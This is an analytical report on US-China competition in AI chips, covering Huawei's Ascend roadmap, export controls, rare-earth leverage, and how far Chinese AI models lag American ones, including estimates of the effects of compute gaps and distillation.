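Huawei has tried to make better use of scarce memory by splitting the Ascend 950 into two versions. A model first processes the whole prompt, which mainly takes arithmetic, and then generates the answer piece by piece, which requires reading the model's weights from memory repeatedly. The 950PR is for processing prompts and uses slower memory that China can make in quantity. The 950DT has two and a half times the memory bandwidth and is better at generating answers. Huawei designs both kinds of memory and sells them under its own name, but it depends on CXMT or another manufacturer to produce them, so it still faces the shortage.

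Huawei's long-term plan is to stack processor dies, which it calls LogicFolding. Two layers can hold nearly twice as many transistors in the same area without finer lithography, and some signals travel shorter distances. Huawei is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool. It reports that its first folded phone chip has 54 percent more transistors for its area and can either use 41 percent less power or run 13 percent faster.

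Stacking large AI dies is much harder than stacking small ones. Suppose a factory bonds dies in pairs without testing them first. If 70 percent of small dies work, about half of the stacks will have two good dies. If only 12 percent of large dies work, about 1 percent of the stacks will have two good dies. AI chips also produce far more heat, which is hard to remove from between the layers. Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030, while Nvidia is expected to stack much denser dies from 2028.

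Export controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding two layers. Besi, a Dutch company that leads the market for one important type of bonding tool, made 45 percent of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of the year. The controls do cover the machines that fill vertical connections with copper, which Huawei would need for stacks of three or more layers. The United States and its allies could make LogicFolding harder by restricting the bonding tools too, although Chinese companies have begun developing their own.

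In September 2026, Huawei moved the planned launch of its Ascend 960DT chip forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). Peddie, a graphics industry analyst, adds that Huawei admitted it could not keep up with demand. Launching a better chip sooner will help Huawei's customers, but it will not provide more memory for those chips.

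### The case for a Chinese chip boom

Chinese chip companies are growing very fast. Biren, a designer smaller than Huawei, increased its revenue nearly twentyfold in a year, to $184 million in the first half of 2026. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) reports a projection that Huawei will have roughly 60 percent of China's AI chip market by the end of 2026. Huawei's output is only part of China's total, because Cambricon sells chips to customers including ByteDance, and Baidu and Alibaba design their own, such as Alibaba's Zhenwu V900. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of China's domestic AI compute, which would put the country's total output for 2026 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or just under 5 percent of Nvidia's.

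Chinese chip manufacturers are also reporting strong sales. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the state newspaper Global Times (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). The same paper reported that CXMT's revenue was seven times what it had been a year earlier (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). These results show strong demand and give the companies money to expand, but they are a poor measure of AI chip output. SMIC makes many other kinds of chips, and CXMT's chief executive attributed its growth partly to higher memory prices during a worldwide shortage.

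Chinese developers have also trained or launched some important models on Chinese hardware. The software company iFlytek reportedly trained one entirely on domestic chips as early as January 2024. Meituan says it has since done the same, and DeepSeek optimized V4 for Ascend chips. Skilled teams can therefore use Chinese chips for important models if they are willing to put up with the difficulties, but these examples don't show that China can make enough chips for every developer that wants to use them.

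Some analysts project that China will have a surplus of AI chips by 2028, but that would require either much more high-bandwidth memory than Epoch AI expects or much slower growth in demand. China could plausibly have more processor dies than it can use, since SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. But those dies need suitable memory to become finished AI chips. And by ChinaTalk's estimates, serving China's AI users in 2026 could take two and a half times Huawei's output for the year. Chinese companies might also have unsold domestic chips while still being short of good ones for training.

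### A larger share of a smaller supply

Huawei can dominate the Chinese market if few foreign chips reach it, even as its output falls further behind Nvidia's. The table compares the roughly 40,000 H200s that had reached the mainland by mid-November 2026 with the million that Washington might have allowed. For simplicity, it leaves out smuggled chips and other suppliers, and assumes that Huawei sells all its chips in China.

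| | 40,000 H200s arrive | 1 million H200s arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | 880,000 | 880,000 |
| New compute from both companies in China | 920,000 | 1,880,000 |
| Huawei's share of that compute | 96% | 47% |
| Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Keeping out the H200s doubles Huawei's market share, even though Huawei makes no more chips, and leaves China with half as much new compute. A higher market share therefore doesn't by itself show that the controls have failed or that China no longer needs Nvidia, because Huawei's share also rises when foreign supply disappears.

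Market share still matters for the future, because each sale brings Huawei money and users. If Huawei later has chips to spare, it could also sell more abroad. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that the company is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt.

### Did the controls speed up substitution?

China wanted to replace foreign chips long before the US export controls of October 2022. A 2017 national AI plan identified hardware as one of the country's weaknesses, and Huawei released its first Ascend 910 in 2019. But the US had also put pressure on China before 2022, acting against ZTE in 2018 and against Huawei's foreign chip supply in 2020.

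The effort grew much larger after 2022. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment that year but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, according to SemiAnalysis. A state investment fund that started in 2024 put $2 billion into CXMT. Chinese buyers also moved away from Nvidia, which had about 90 percent of China's AI chip market before the controls. By May 2025, Huang put its share at 50 percent. Some of this growth would have come anyway with the worldwide AI boom, but Huawei's sudden equipment purchases are hard to explain without the loss of its foreign suppliers.

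Restrictions on Nvidia's sales send customers to Huawei, while restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many chips Huawei can make. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that with enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei could have made more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI now expects it to make 1.5 million Ascend chips of all kinds that year. Because Huawei already can't meet demand, extra customers do little to raise its output in the short run, and the limits on supply have probably had the larger effect so far. This could change in the 2030s if the money and experience Huawei gains now help China replace the restricted machines.

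If Huawei could still use TSMC, it would probably have its best chips made in Taiwan, which would give China more compute but make it more reliant on a foreign manufacturer. The controls therefore sped up Chinese chip manufacturing more than chip design, which was already well under way.

After BIS issued its rule of November 2026, Chinese chip designers turned to domestic suppliers and began developing more technology themselves, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*. Industry insiders told the outlet that the rule could disrupt supplies in the short term, depending on enforcement and on how much Chinese factories can make. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) describes a shortage that is slowing AI development and pushing firms toward Chinese chips.

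Ma quotes industry observers who say the shift to domestic chips is irreversible whether Washington tightens its controls or relaxes them. Ma's article appeared in a state newspaper, which has an obvious reason to present American restrictions as futile. But if the observers are right, Washington would gain little by relaxing the controls in the hope of slowing China's chip industry. Tighter controls would do little to strengthen Beijing's resolve, though they could still reduce China's supply of machines and memory.

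### Why equipment controls need allies

If American companies alone stop selling chipmaking machines to China, their foreign competitors can take the business. Lam Research, an American company, and Tokyo Electron of Japan both make machines that etch the vertical connections in stacked chips. When controls cover only American companies, Lam loses sales and China can still buy the machines from Tokyo Electron.

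Washington usually exempts Dutch and Japanese companies from its equipment rules because their governments have their own controls. SemiAnalysis found that matching controls often came six months later or not at all, which gave Chinese factories time to order years' worth of machines. Many important suppliers were earning well over 40 percent of their revenue in China. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan had matching rules on re-exports, so a restricted machine could reach China through a third country. Even a few weeks' notice can undo much of a control's effect, as Samsung's rush to ship memory in December 2024 shows.

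The United States had similar problems during the Cold War. In 1949 it set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. Most of its NATO allies joined, as did Japan. Members agreed on lists of banned goods, but the arrangement was informal and had no treaty. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for the controls on China, describes how members broke the rules even though they faced a common military threat. In 1987, American analysts discovered that Soviet submarine propellers had become much quieter. Investigators found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets the advanced milling machines used to make the propellers.

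CoCom may still have slowed the Soviet Union. The official who ran the Pentagon's export controls estimated in 1978 that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet economy was the larger obstacle, because it was bad at spreading and improving the technology it obtained. China's companies are good at both. They also do far more business with America's allies than Soviet companies did, so those allies have more to lose by refusing to sell to them.

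CoCom's lists of controlled exports grew over time, which made them harder to enforce and gave members more reason to cheat. The United States sometimes responded by applying its own law to allied companies, which caused crises in its alliances. It could do the same today through the foreign direct product rule, or through the MATCH Act now before Congress, but an allied government that resents the pressure may enforce the controls less carefully.

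CoCom has no full successor. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, has 42 members, including Russia, and lets each decide what to export. China is not a member, and the members have not agreed to target it. Washington therefore has to negotiate separately with the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

Today's controls have one advantage over CoCom's, which is that only ASML makes EUV machines, so a single government can keep them from China. Chinese factories also need foreign engineers to maintain many of the machines they already have. The Trump administration has negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan to stop ASML's and Tokyo Electron's staff from doing this work in China. A servicing ban could reduce the output of machines that China bought legally or stockpiled, but Dutch and Japanese companies would lose business, so the ban depends on their governments' consent.

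## What can China withhold in return?

China can withhold refined rare earths and other minerals that American factories cannot yet get elsewhere in large enough amounts. After it restricted them in 2025, car plants ran short within weeks, and Washington lifted or suspended several technology restrictions. Most of these were only weeks or months old, and the main controls on AI chips stayed in place. The truce that followed runs until January 2027, when Beijing could respond to tighter chip controls by restoring its mineral restrictions.

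### What China controls

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals that are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate from one another. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, a briefing on American exposure to Chinese rare earths, estimates that China mines about 60 percent of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90 percent. China also makes close to 90 percent of finished permanent magnets, the main product made from rare earths. The United States buys at least 71 percent of its rare earths directly from China.

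The most common rare-earth magnets combine neodymium with iron and boron. Small amounts of dysprosium or terbium keep the magnets from losing their magnetism when they get hot, so carmakers need these metals for electric motors and weapons makers need them for guided missiles. A finished AI processor contains very little rare-earth material, but the factories that make it need some. Precise motors in chipmaking machines use rare-earth magnets, and yttrium coatings protect the chambers where other machines etch silicon.

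China also dominates the supply of several minerals outside this group. Manufacturers use gallium in radar and power chips, germanium in infrared lenses and optical fiber, and antimony in ammunition. Beijing banned exports of all three to the United States on December 3, 2024, the day after Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China.

According to the briefing, an F-35 fighter needs about 920 pounds of rare-earth materials and a Virginia-class submarine about 9,200. These amounts are small next to civilian demand. A hundred F-35s would need about 42 metric tons, while *'On par with what the DoD pursued during the Cold War'* (Lin, 2026) puts American demand for the most common type of magnet at roughly 48,000 metric tons in 2025. The Pentagon could therefore protect itself with a modest stockpile more easily than carmakers could, if it stored the right metals.

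### How Beijing copied American export rules

China once used this power informally. In 2010, after Japan detained a Chinese trawler captain near disputed islands, Chinese customs stopped shipments of rare earths to Japan, and prices rose about tenfold over the following year. Farrell notes that some observers doubted that Beijing had ordered systematic restrictions.

In April 2025, in retaliation for new American tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. In October it added five more and claimed authority over goods made outside China. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese license to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of its value. For example, a Dutch company selling a $1 million machine to a customer in Taiwan would have needed a license if the machine contained $1,000 worth of Chinese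 rare earths. Officials would have reviewed case by case any sales for use in advanced chips, the machines that make them, or AI with possible military uses.

These rules closely resemble the foreign direct product rule, which Washington uses to control chips made in Taiwan. Farrell thinks China copied it deliberately. Chinese officials also demanded detailed information from companies applying for licenses, much as the Biden administration pressed TSMC and others in 2021 for data about their customers. A licensing office can use this information to learn which foreign weapons makers depend on which suppliers, even if it approves every sale.

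### The bargaining of 2025

The April licensing requirement caused shortages almost at once. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May because it ran out of rare-earth parts, and aerospace companies rationed what they had. The two governments had agreed in Geneva that month to lower tariffs, but American officials complained that China was approving mineral exports too slowly. Washington then told the main suppliers of chip design software to stop selling to China without a license.

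Negotiators meeting in London in June agreed on a framework under which China would approve more rare earth exports and the United States would lift some of its recent restrictions. In early July, Washington allowed sales of the design software again, and later that month it promised Nvidia licenses for the H20.

The calm lasted until September 29, when BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China announced its October rules ten days later, and President Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100 percent. At the end of October, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to suspend both sets of rules for a year. The parts of China's rules that applied abroad had not yet taken effect.

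The evidence that one government traded a particular control for another is much stronger in some cases than in others:

| American step | Chinese step | Evidence of a trade |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts limits on chip design software, July 2025 | Approves more rare-earth exports | Strong: China's commerce ministry described reciprocal steps under the London framework |
| Promises H20 licenses, July 2025 | Approves more rare-earth exports | Fairly strong: Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the sales were part of the deal on magnets |
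| Suspends the rule on affiliates, November 2025 | Suspends its October rules | Strong: the White House listed both in the same agreement |
| Opens H200 sales to case-by-case review, January 2026 | None announced | Weak: the timing fits, but the administration had other reasons |

Lutnick also defended the H20 sales as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent, so minerals may have been only part of the motive for allowing them. According to *Weaponizing Interdependence*, an essay from the Council on Foreign Relations, Beijing also put pressure on Washington by shutting out American farm goods, counting on farm states to complain.

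China got less from this bargaining than the number of concessions suggests. The limits on design software lasted about six weeks, the rule on affiliates about as long, and the H20 ban three months. Lifting them mostly returned Chinese companies to where they had been in early 2025. Washington kept its controls on Nvidia's best chips, high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines. The H200 decision went further by allowing sales of a chip that Washington had long kept from China, but it is also the concession with the least evidence that Washington made it in exchange for something.

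### The truce at the end of 2026

On November 9, 2026, the United States and China each extended a suspension of export controls through January 10, 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the US rule on affiliates suspended. China extended its pause on new rare earth controls but gave no further details, according to *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. China still requires the export licenses it introduced in April 2025 for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium.

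A week later, BIS issued its rule on remote access to AI chips. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the rule could strain an unwritten bargain in which Washington avoids new technology restrictions and China keeps exporting minerals. Neither government has published such a bargain. American officials were already complaining that magnets were arriving too slowly. The delays could be deliberate pressure or the result of reviewing each sale.

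A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction," according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's own suspended rules, however, would reach foreign companies in much the same way. The commerce ministry, which issues the mineral licenses, promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

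China could have retaliated by letting its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony expire on November 27. Instead it extended the suspension to January 27, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China still bans exports of dual-use items, goods with both civilian and military uses, to American military users.

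Washington therefore tightened its controls on rented compute without immediately losing access to Chinese minerals. But both extensions are short and expire before February 17, when foreign data centers already serving large Chinese customers must have American licenses. Beijing can wait to see how strictly BIS applies its rule before deciding about minerals.

### How soon the United States can replace Chinese minerals

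American sources supplied about 300 metric tons of the most common type of magnet in 2025, less than 1 percent of demand. Lin reports that companies are on track to have capacity for about 5,000 tons by the end of 2026. If they added another 5,000 tons every year and demand stayed the same, capacity would meet demand in mid-2035. Imports from allies could shorten the wait, but new factories rarely reach full output at once. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* also forecasts that most new projects will not reach full scale until about 2035.

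The methods for refining rare earths are well known, and Western companies developed many of them decades ago. Refining them profitably has been harder, because Chinese subsidies and low prices drove out competitors, and investors in a new refinery have to worry that China will cut prices again. The Pentagon has tried to remove this risk for MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, by guaranteeing it $110 a kilogram for its magnet material for ten years. If the market price were $70, the government would pay the other $40. The Pentagon also took a stake of about 15 percent in the company.

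MP Materials expects to begin shipping magnets to General Motors by the end of the year and to start commercial-scale production of two heavy rare earths, according to Griffin (2026) in *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. Heavy rare earths, which include dysprosium and terbium, have been a particular weakness for the United States because it had almost no capacity to separate them on a large scale. Phoenix Tailings, which extracts rare earths from mining waste, has a $500 million Pentagon loan for a factory that will take 14 to 18 months to build, according to Tang, Funk and Ngowi (2026) in *US faces new pressure to build weapons without China's rare earth magnets*. Most new American mines will take longer to open.

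Stockpiles can help sooner. *Project Vault Moves from Concept to Execution* (Baskaran, 2026) reports that the trading companies Glencore and Mercuria committed $1 billion in September to Project Vault, a planned $12 billion reserve for American manufacturers. But a government that stockpiles scarce minerals competes for them with the factories it wants to protect. Defense companies have warned that the plan could raise prices, according to MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026).

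From January 1, 2027, US law will bar the Pentagon from buying rare-earth magnets if any stage of their production took place in China. The ban gives new suppliers a guaranteed customer, but it will also contribute to a shortage, because it takes effect while the war in the Middle East is using up missiles that need these magnets.

### Which lever lasts longer?

Each government can cut off something the other needs, but the effects differ:

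| | Chinese minerals | American computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks to months, as factories use up their stocks | Immediate for rented chips; a year or more for owned ones |
| Substitution | Known technology, but perhaps until 2035 at full scale | Blocked by machines and memory that China cannot freely buy; a large gap probably remains in 2030 |
| Cost to the country using it | Lost exports and possible disruption for Chinese manufacturers | Lost sales, recently about 2 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue |
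| Durability | Weakens as other countries build mines and refineries | Weakens as China builds chip factories, though Nvidia's chips keep improving |

Camba (2026) argues in *The Burn and the Choke*, published by the national security website War on the Rocks, that American chip controls will stay effective longer than Chinese restrictions on minerals. A mineral cutoff raises prices, which attracts investment elsewhere, as happened after 2010, when Japan found new suppliers. Chip controls remain effective because each generation of American chips leaves Chinese buyers further behind. They can also target particular chips, while a broad mineral ban disrupts China's own magnet and motor makers. As evidence of this disruption, Camba cites a 40 percent jump in the Chinese price of one rare-earth material in August 2025. The jump is weak evidence about what a ban would do, because it followed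 a disruption to shipments, and an export ban could also leave more material for Chinese factories.

Events since January have weakened parts of Camba's argument. Camba expected sales of slower American chips to keep Chinese companies dependent, but Beijing turned away most of the H200s. Camba also thought Chinese purchases would help pay for Nvidia's next chips, but Nvidia now earns almost nothing from legal sales in China. Its chips are still improving, which supports the larger claim that the American lead can last without Chinese money.

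Even after spending years finding other suppliers, a country can still depend on China enough for Beijing to use export cutoffs as leverage. In early 2026, some fifteen years after the first cutoff, Beijing again stopped exports of certain controlled materials to Japan, this time in a dispute over Taiwan.

CFR's essay and Farrell and Newman's work focus more on what China can already do. CFR calls American leverage considerable but "not unlimited," and sees China's successful resistance in 2025 as an important precedent. Programmable Mutter quotes Farrell and Newman as saying that Washington was already "ratcheting back its own threats" that summer to keep adversaries from crippling parts of the American economy. In October, Farrell added that China was better placed than the Trump administration to plan its use of economic pressure, partly because the National Security Council had lost more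 than half its staff. He also expected Beijing to make mistakes, because it had little experience using rules to apply such pressure and the United States had many ways to retaliate.

These views are compatible, because Camba's is about which side could hold out longer and the others are about which side can win a concession now. In the bargaining model described earlier, the side under more political pressure concedes half the difference. Suppose each country cuts the other off completely, and after two months the pressure is 6 on Washington and 2 on Beijing. Washington then concedes 2. After two years the figures might be reversed, and Beijing would concede 2. The United States' longer-lasting leverage helps only if Washington can get through the first months without giving in.

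### How minerals limit chip controls

A mineral reserve would therefore also strengthen Washington's position on chips. In the example, Washington would not have to concede anything if it had stored enough magnets to reduce the early pressure on it from 6 to 2. The reserve would have to last only until the loss of computing power began to hurt China, or until American and allied factories could supply the most urgent needs, rather than until 2035.

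The suspended rule on affiliates is the clearest example of what Washington is giving up because of the mineral threat. Sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies already need a license, so the suspension matters more for older chipmaking machines, parts and software. A listed Chinese company may be able to get these through an unlisted subsidiary. If Washington lets the rule return on January 10, China will probably restore its October controls.

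Stricter controls on chipmaking machines could be the hardest to impose because they require cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies also need Chinese minerals. Beijing can pressure those governments directly, as it has already done with Japan. Washington would find it easier to win their support if it could offer them minerals from its own reserve or new allied refineries.

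## Does less computing power mean weaker AI?

Chinese companies have built models nearly as capable as American ones with far less computing power, though most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind. The companies have also had trouble serving everyone who wants to use their models. A simple calculation from the gap in computing power would predict a longer lag. Chinese companies have also rented chips and trained on the outputs of American models, which probably explains much of why the lag is shorter, and the US government is now trying to restrict both practices.

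### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers usually measure China's lag in AI by how long ago an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. Epoch AI found that Chinese models were seven months behind on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

This requires a common scale, because developers test their models on different tasks. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests using item response theory, a method first developed for scoring exams. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing center, uses a simple version of the same method:

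probability of success = σ(model's ability − task's difficulty)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, so it can compare models evaluated on different tests.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found that DeepSeek's new model was about eight months behind. It scored 460 points below GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. If V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance.

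The result depends heavily on the choice of tests. V4 Pro matches American models only two months old, according to DeepSeek's own figures. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so the private result is better evidence. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the answer, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

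In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came much closer to the American leaders. Fortune (2026) reported that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected such a model from China for at least another six months. One American analyst said China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog analysis (scaling01, 2026), found very different lags on two indexes. Kimi K3 did better on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agent work and short programming tasks, than on Epoch AI's index, which covers a broader range of abilities. Its Epoch AI score was preliminary, however.

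Kimi K3 was much weaker than the top American models at hacking. It scored 32 percent on a British and American test of how well models exploit software flaws, while the top American models averaged 76 percent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get that level of help.

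Two other estimates cover open-weight models. One is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The other is a September study by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which Tom's Hardware reported on in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

| Source | Chinese models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
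| Epoch AI | Best models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average |
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models, September 2026 | 4 |

Expressing the gap as a percentage can make it sound smaller. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, puts it at about 3 percent. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3's preliminary score of 155.5 was also less than 3 percent below the 160 of Anthropic's Fable 5. But Epoch AI finds that the top score rises by about 14 points a year, so the 4.5-point difference represents nearly four months of progress.

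All these lags concern past models. China may need longer to match today's best American models, especially as American labs sometimes use a model internally before they release it. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview in February 2026, six weeks before its launch. By scaling01's projection, Moonshot and Zhipu would match that model's score in late December, eight to nine months after the launch. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since that launch.

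### What a tenfold gap in compute would predict

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). How long a lag this should cause depends on how quickly developers learn to get the same results from less computing. Suppose the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor *g* each year. A country with *k* times less compute must wait until the requirement has fallen by a factor of *k*:

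lag in years = ln(*k*) ÷ ln(*g*)

If *k* is 10, the lag is about 2.1 years when *g* is 3, and 0.9 years when *g* is 13. Both values of *g* are assumptions, though Epoch AI's data gives some support for the lower one. In March 2025 a version of DeepSeek V3 scored well above the original GPT-4 of March 2023, with about one-sixth of the training compute. That implies a *g* of at least 2.5.

Even 0.9 years, or 11 months, is longer than any of the lags in the table. One reason is that the formula holds China's compute constant. If China's compute also grows by a factor *h* each year, the lag shrinks to ln(*k*) ÷ ln(*g* × *h*). The gap may also be smaller than tenfold. American companies have about five times as much compute if the chips that Chinese companies smuggle and rent are counted. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, could reduce the effective gap further.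 The next table shows how much each change shortens the lag, assuming that *h* is 3 and that distillation is worth as much as tripling a lab's compute.

| Assumptions | Lag if *g* = 3 | Lag if *g* = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold gap, constant Chinese compute | 25 months | 11 months |
| Tenfold gap, Chinese compute triples each year | 13 months | 8 months |
| Fivefold gap, constant Chinese compute | 18 months | 8 months |
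| Tenfold gap, constant Chinese compute, distillation | 13 months | 6 months |
| Fivefold gap, Chinese compute triples each year, distillation | 3 months | 2 months |

Several combinations come close to the measured lag, so the lag alone can't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't show that compute is unimportant. With Chinese compute held constant, doubling the compute gap would add about eight months to the lag if *g* is 3 and about three months if *g* is 13.

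Training compute is a poor predictor of any single model's quality. By Epoch AI's estimates, some of them speculative, xAI's Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much training compute as GPT-5 but scored lower. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released three months after GPT-5, used about one-sixteenth as much compute and scored 145, compared with GPT-5's 150.

### Published research, efficient design and concentration

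Chinese labs can save a great deal of work by learning from American research. Even without full details, a lab that knows a method works can avoid many failed experiments. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other labs built their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained one of these, R1, with perhaps a tenth of the compute used to train o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

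But the formula already assumes that Chinese labs get each efficiency improvement as soon as American labs do. Published research therefore explains why the lag isn't much longer than the formula predicts, but not why it is shorter. American labs can also copy Chinese methods, especially when the models are open. Copying still takes compute. A new training run may last three months, and MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs.

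A shortage of computing power may have made Chinese labs more inventive. DeepSeek developed a method called MLA that reduces the memory a model needs while generating answers. CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to use than a similarly capable American model on five of seven tests. A lab with a small budget also loses less when a risky idea fails. Epoch AI still expects the labs with the most compute to innovate faster, because they can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

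A Chinese lab can also make up for having fewer chips by devoting a larger share of them to one model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. Some competing American models may be only about half its size. Moonshot could therefore build a very large model with far less total compute than an American company has, but such a model also takes more compute to run.

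Rented chips probably explain more of Chinese AI's short lag behind American AI than any difference in talent does. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their most advanced models largely in foreign data centers, and Moonshot expects much longer waits between major releases if it loses access to those data centers.

### How much does distillation explain?

To distill a model, a developer sends it large numbers of prompts and trains another model on the answers. A Chinese lab can benefit this way from the computing power used to train an American model without having the chips that training required. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale," as The Next Web reported.

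Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

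Anthropic has made the most detailed accusation. It said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Anthropic competes with these companies and supports restricting them, but it can also see the traffic to its own models.

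That much material could make a difference. Epoch AI notes that a developer can distill DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. The benefit depends on the size of the model being trained. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the largest scored 62 percent on GPQA-Diamond and the smallest 34 percent, compared with 71.5 percent for R1 itself.

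Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation cuts the compute a lab needs severalfold, but not tenfold. A distilled model may do well on the tasks it was trained for but worse on others. Distillation also doesn't fully replace reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own trial and error.

The timing of China's progress is a weaker clue. scaling01 found that the fastest Chinese labs had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025. Distillation could explain this, but it is also easier to repeat known advances than to make new ones, and labs can train specifically for the kinds of tasks on that index.

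If distillation is worth a threefold increase in compute, it shortens the lag in the simple model by 12 months when *g* is 3 and by 5 months when *g* is 13. Distillation could therefore be the largest of several reasons for China's progress. Losing it would set Chinese labs back about as much as losing two-thirds of their compute.

American companies can limit distillation by closing suspicious accounts or keeping their best models from the public. Washington can also restrict foreign access, as it did for 18 days in June 2026 with Anthropic's two most advanced models, though reportedly because of the models' hacking abilities. By November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described pressure on Chinese developers from both the US government and American AI companies. A total block would be hard to enforce because Chinese labs can open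 accounts through intermediaries. Under such a block, American companies would also lose any lawful customers they could not tell apart from the labs.

### Signs of scarcity in Chinese labs

Chinese labs have had trouble meeting demand. After Zhipu released its GLM 4.7 model in December 2025, so many people wanted its coding service that the company cut new sign-ups to 20 percent of their earlier daily level. DeepSeek regularly reports periods of degraded service. Both examples come from a commentary published by the Asia Society that argues for tighter export controls. The controls may not have caused either problem, since chips are scarce worldwide and software faults can also disrupt a service.

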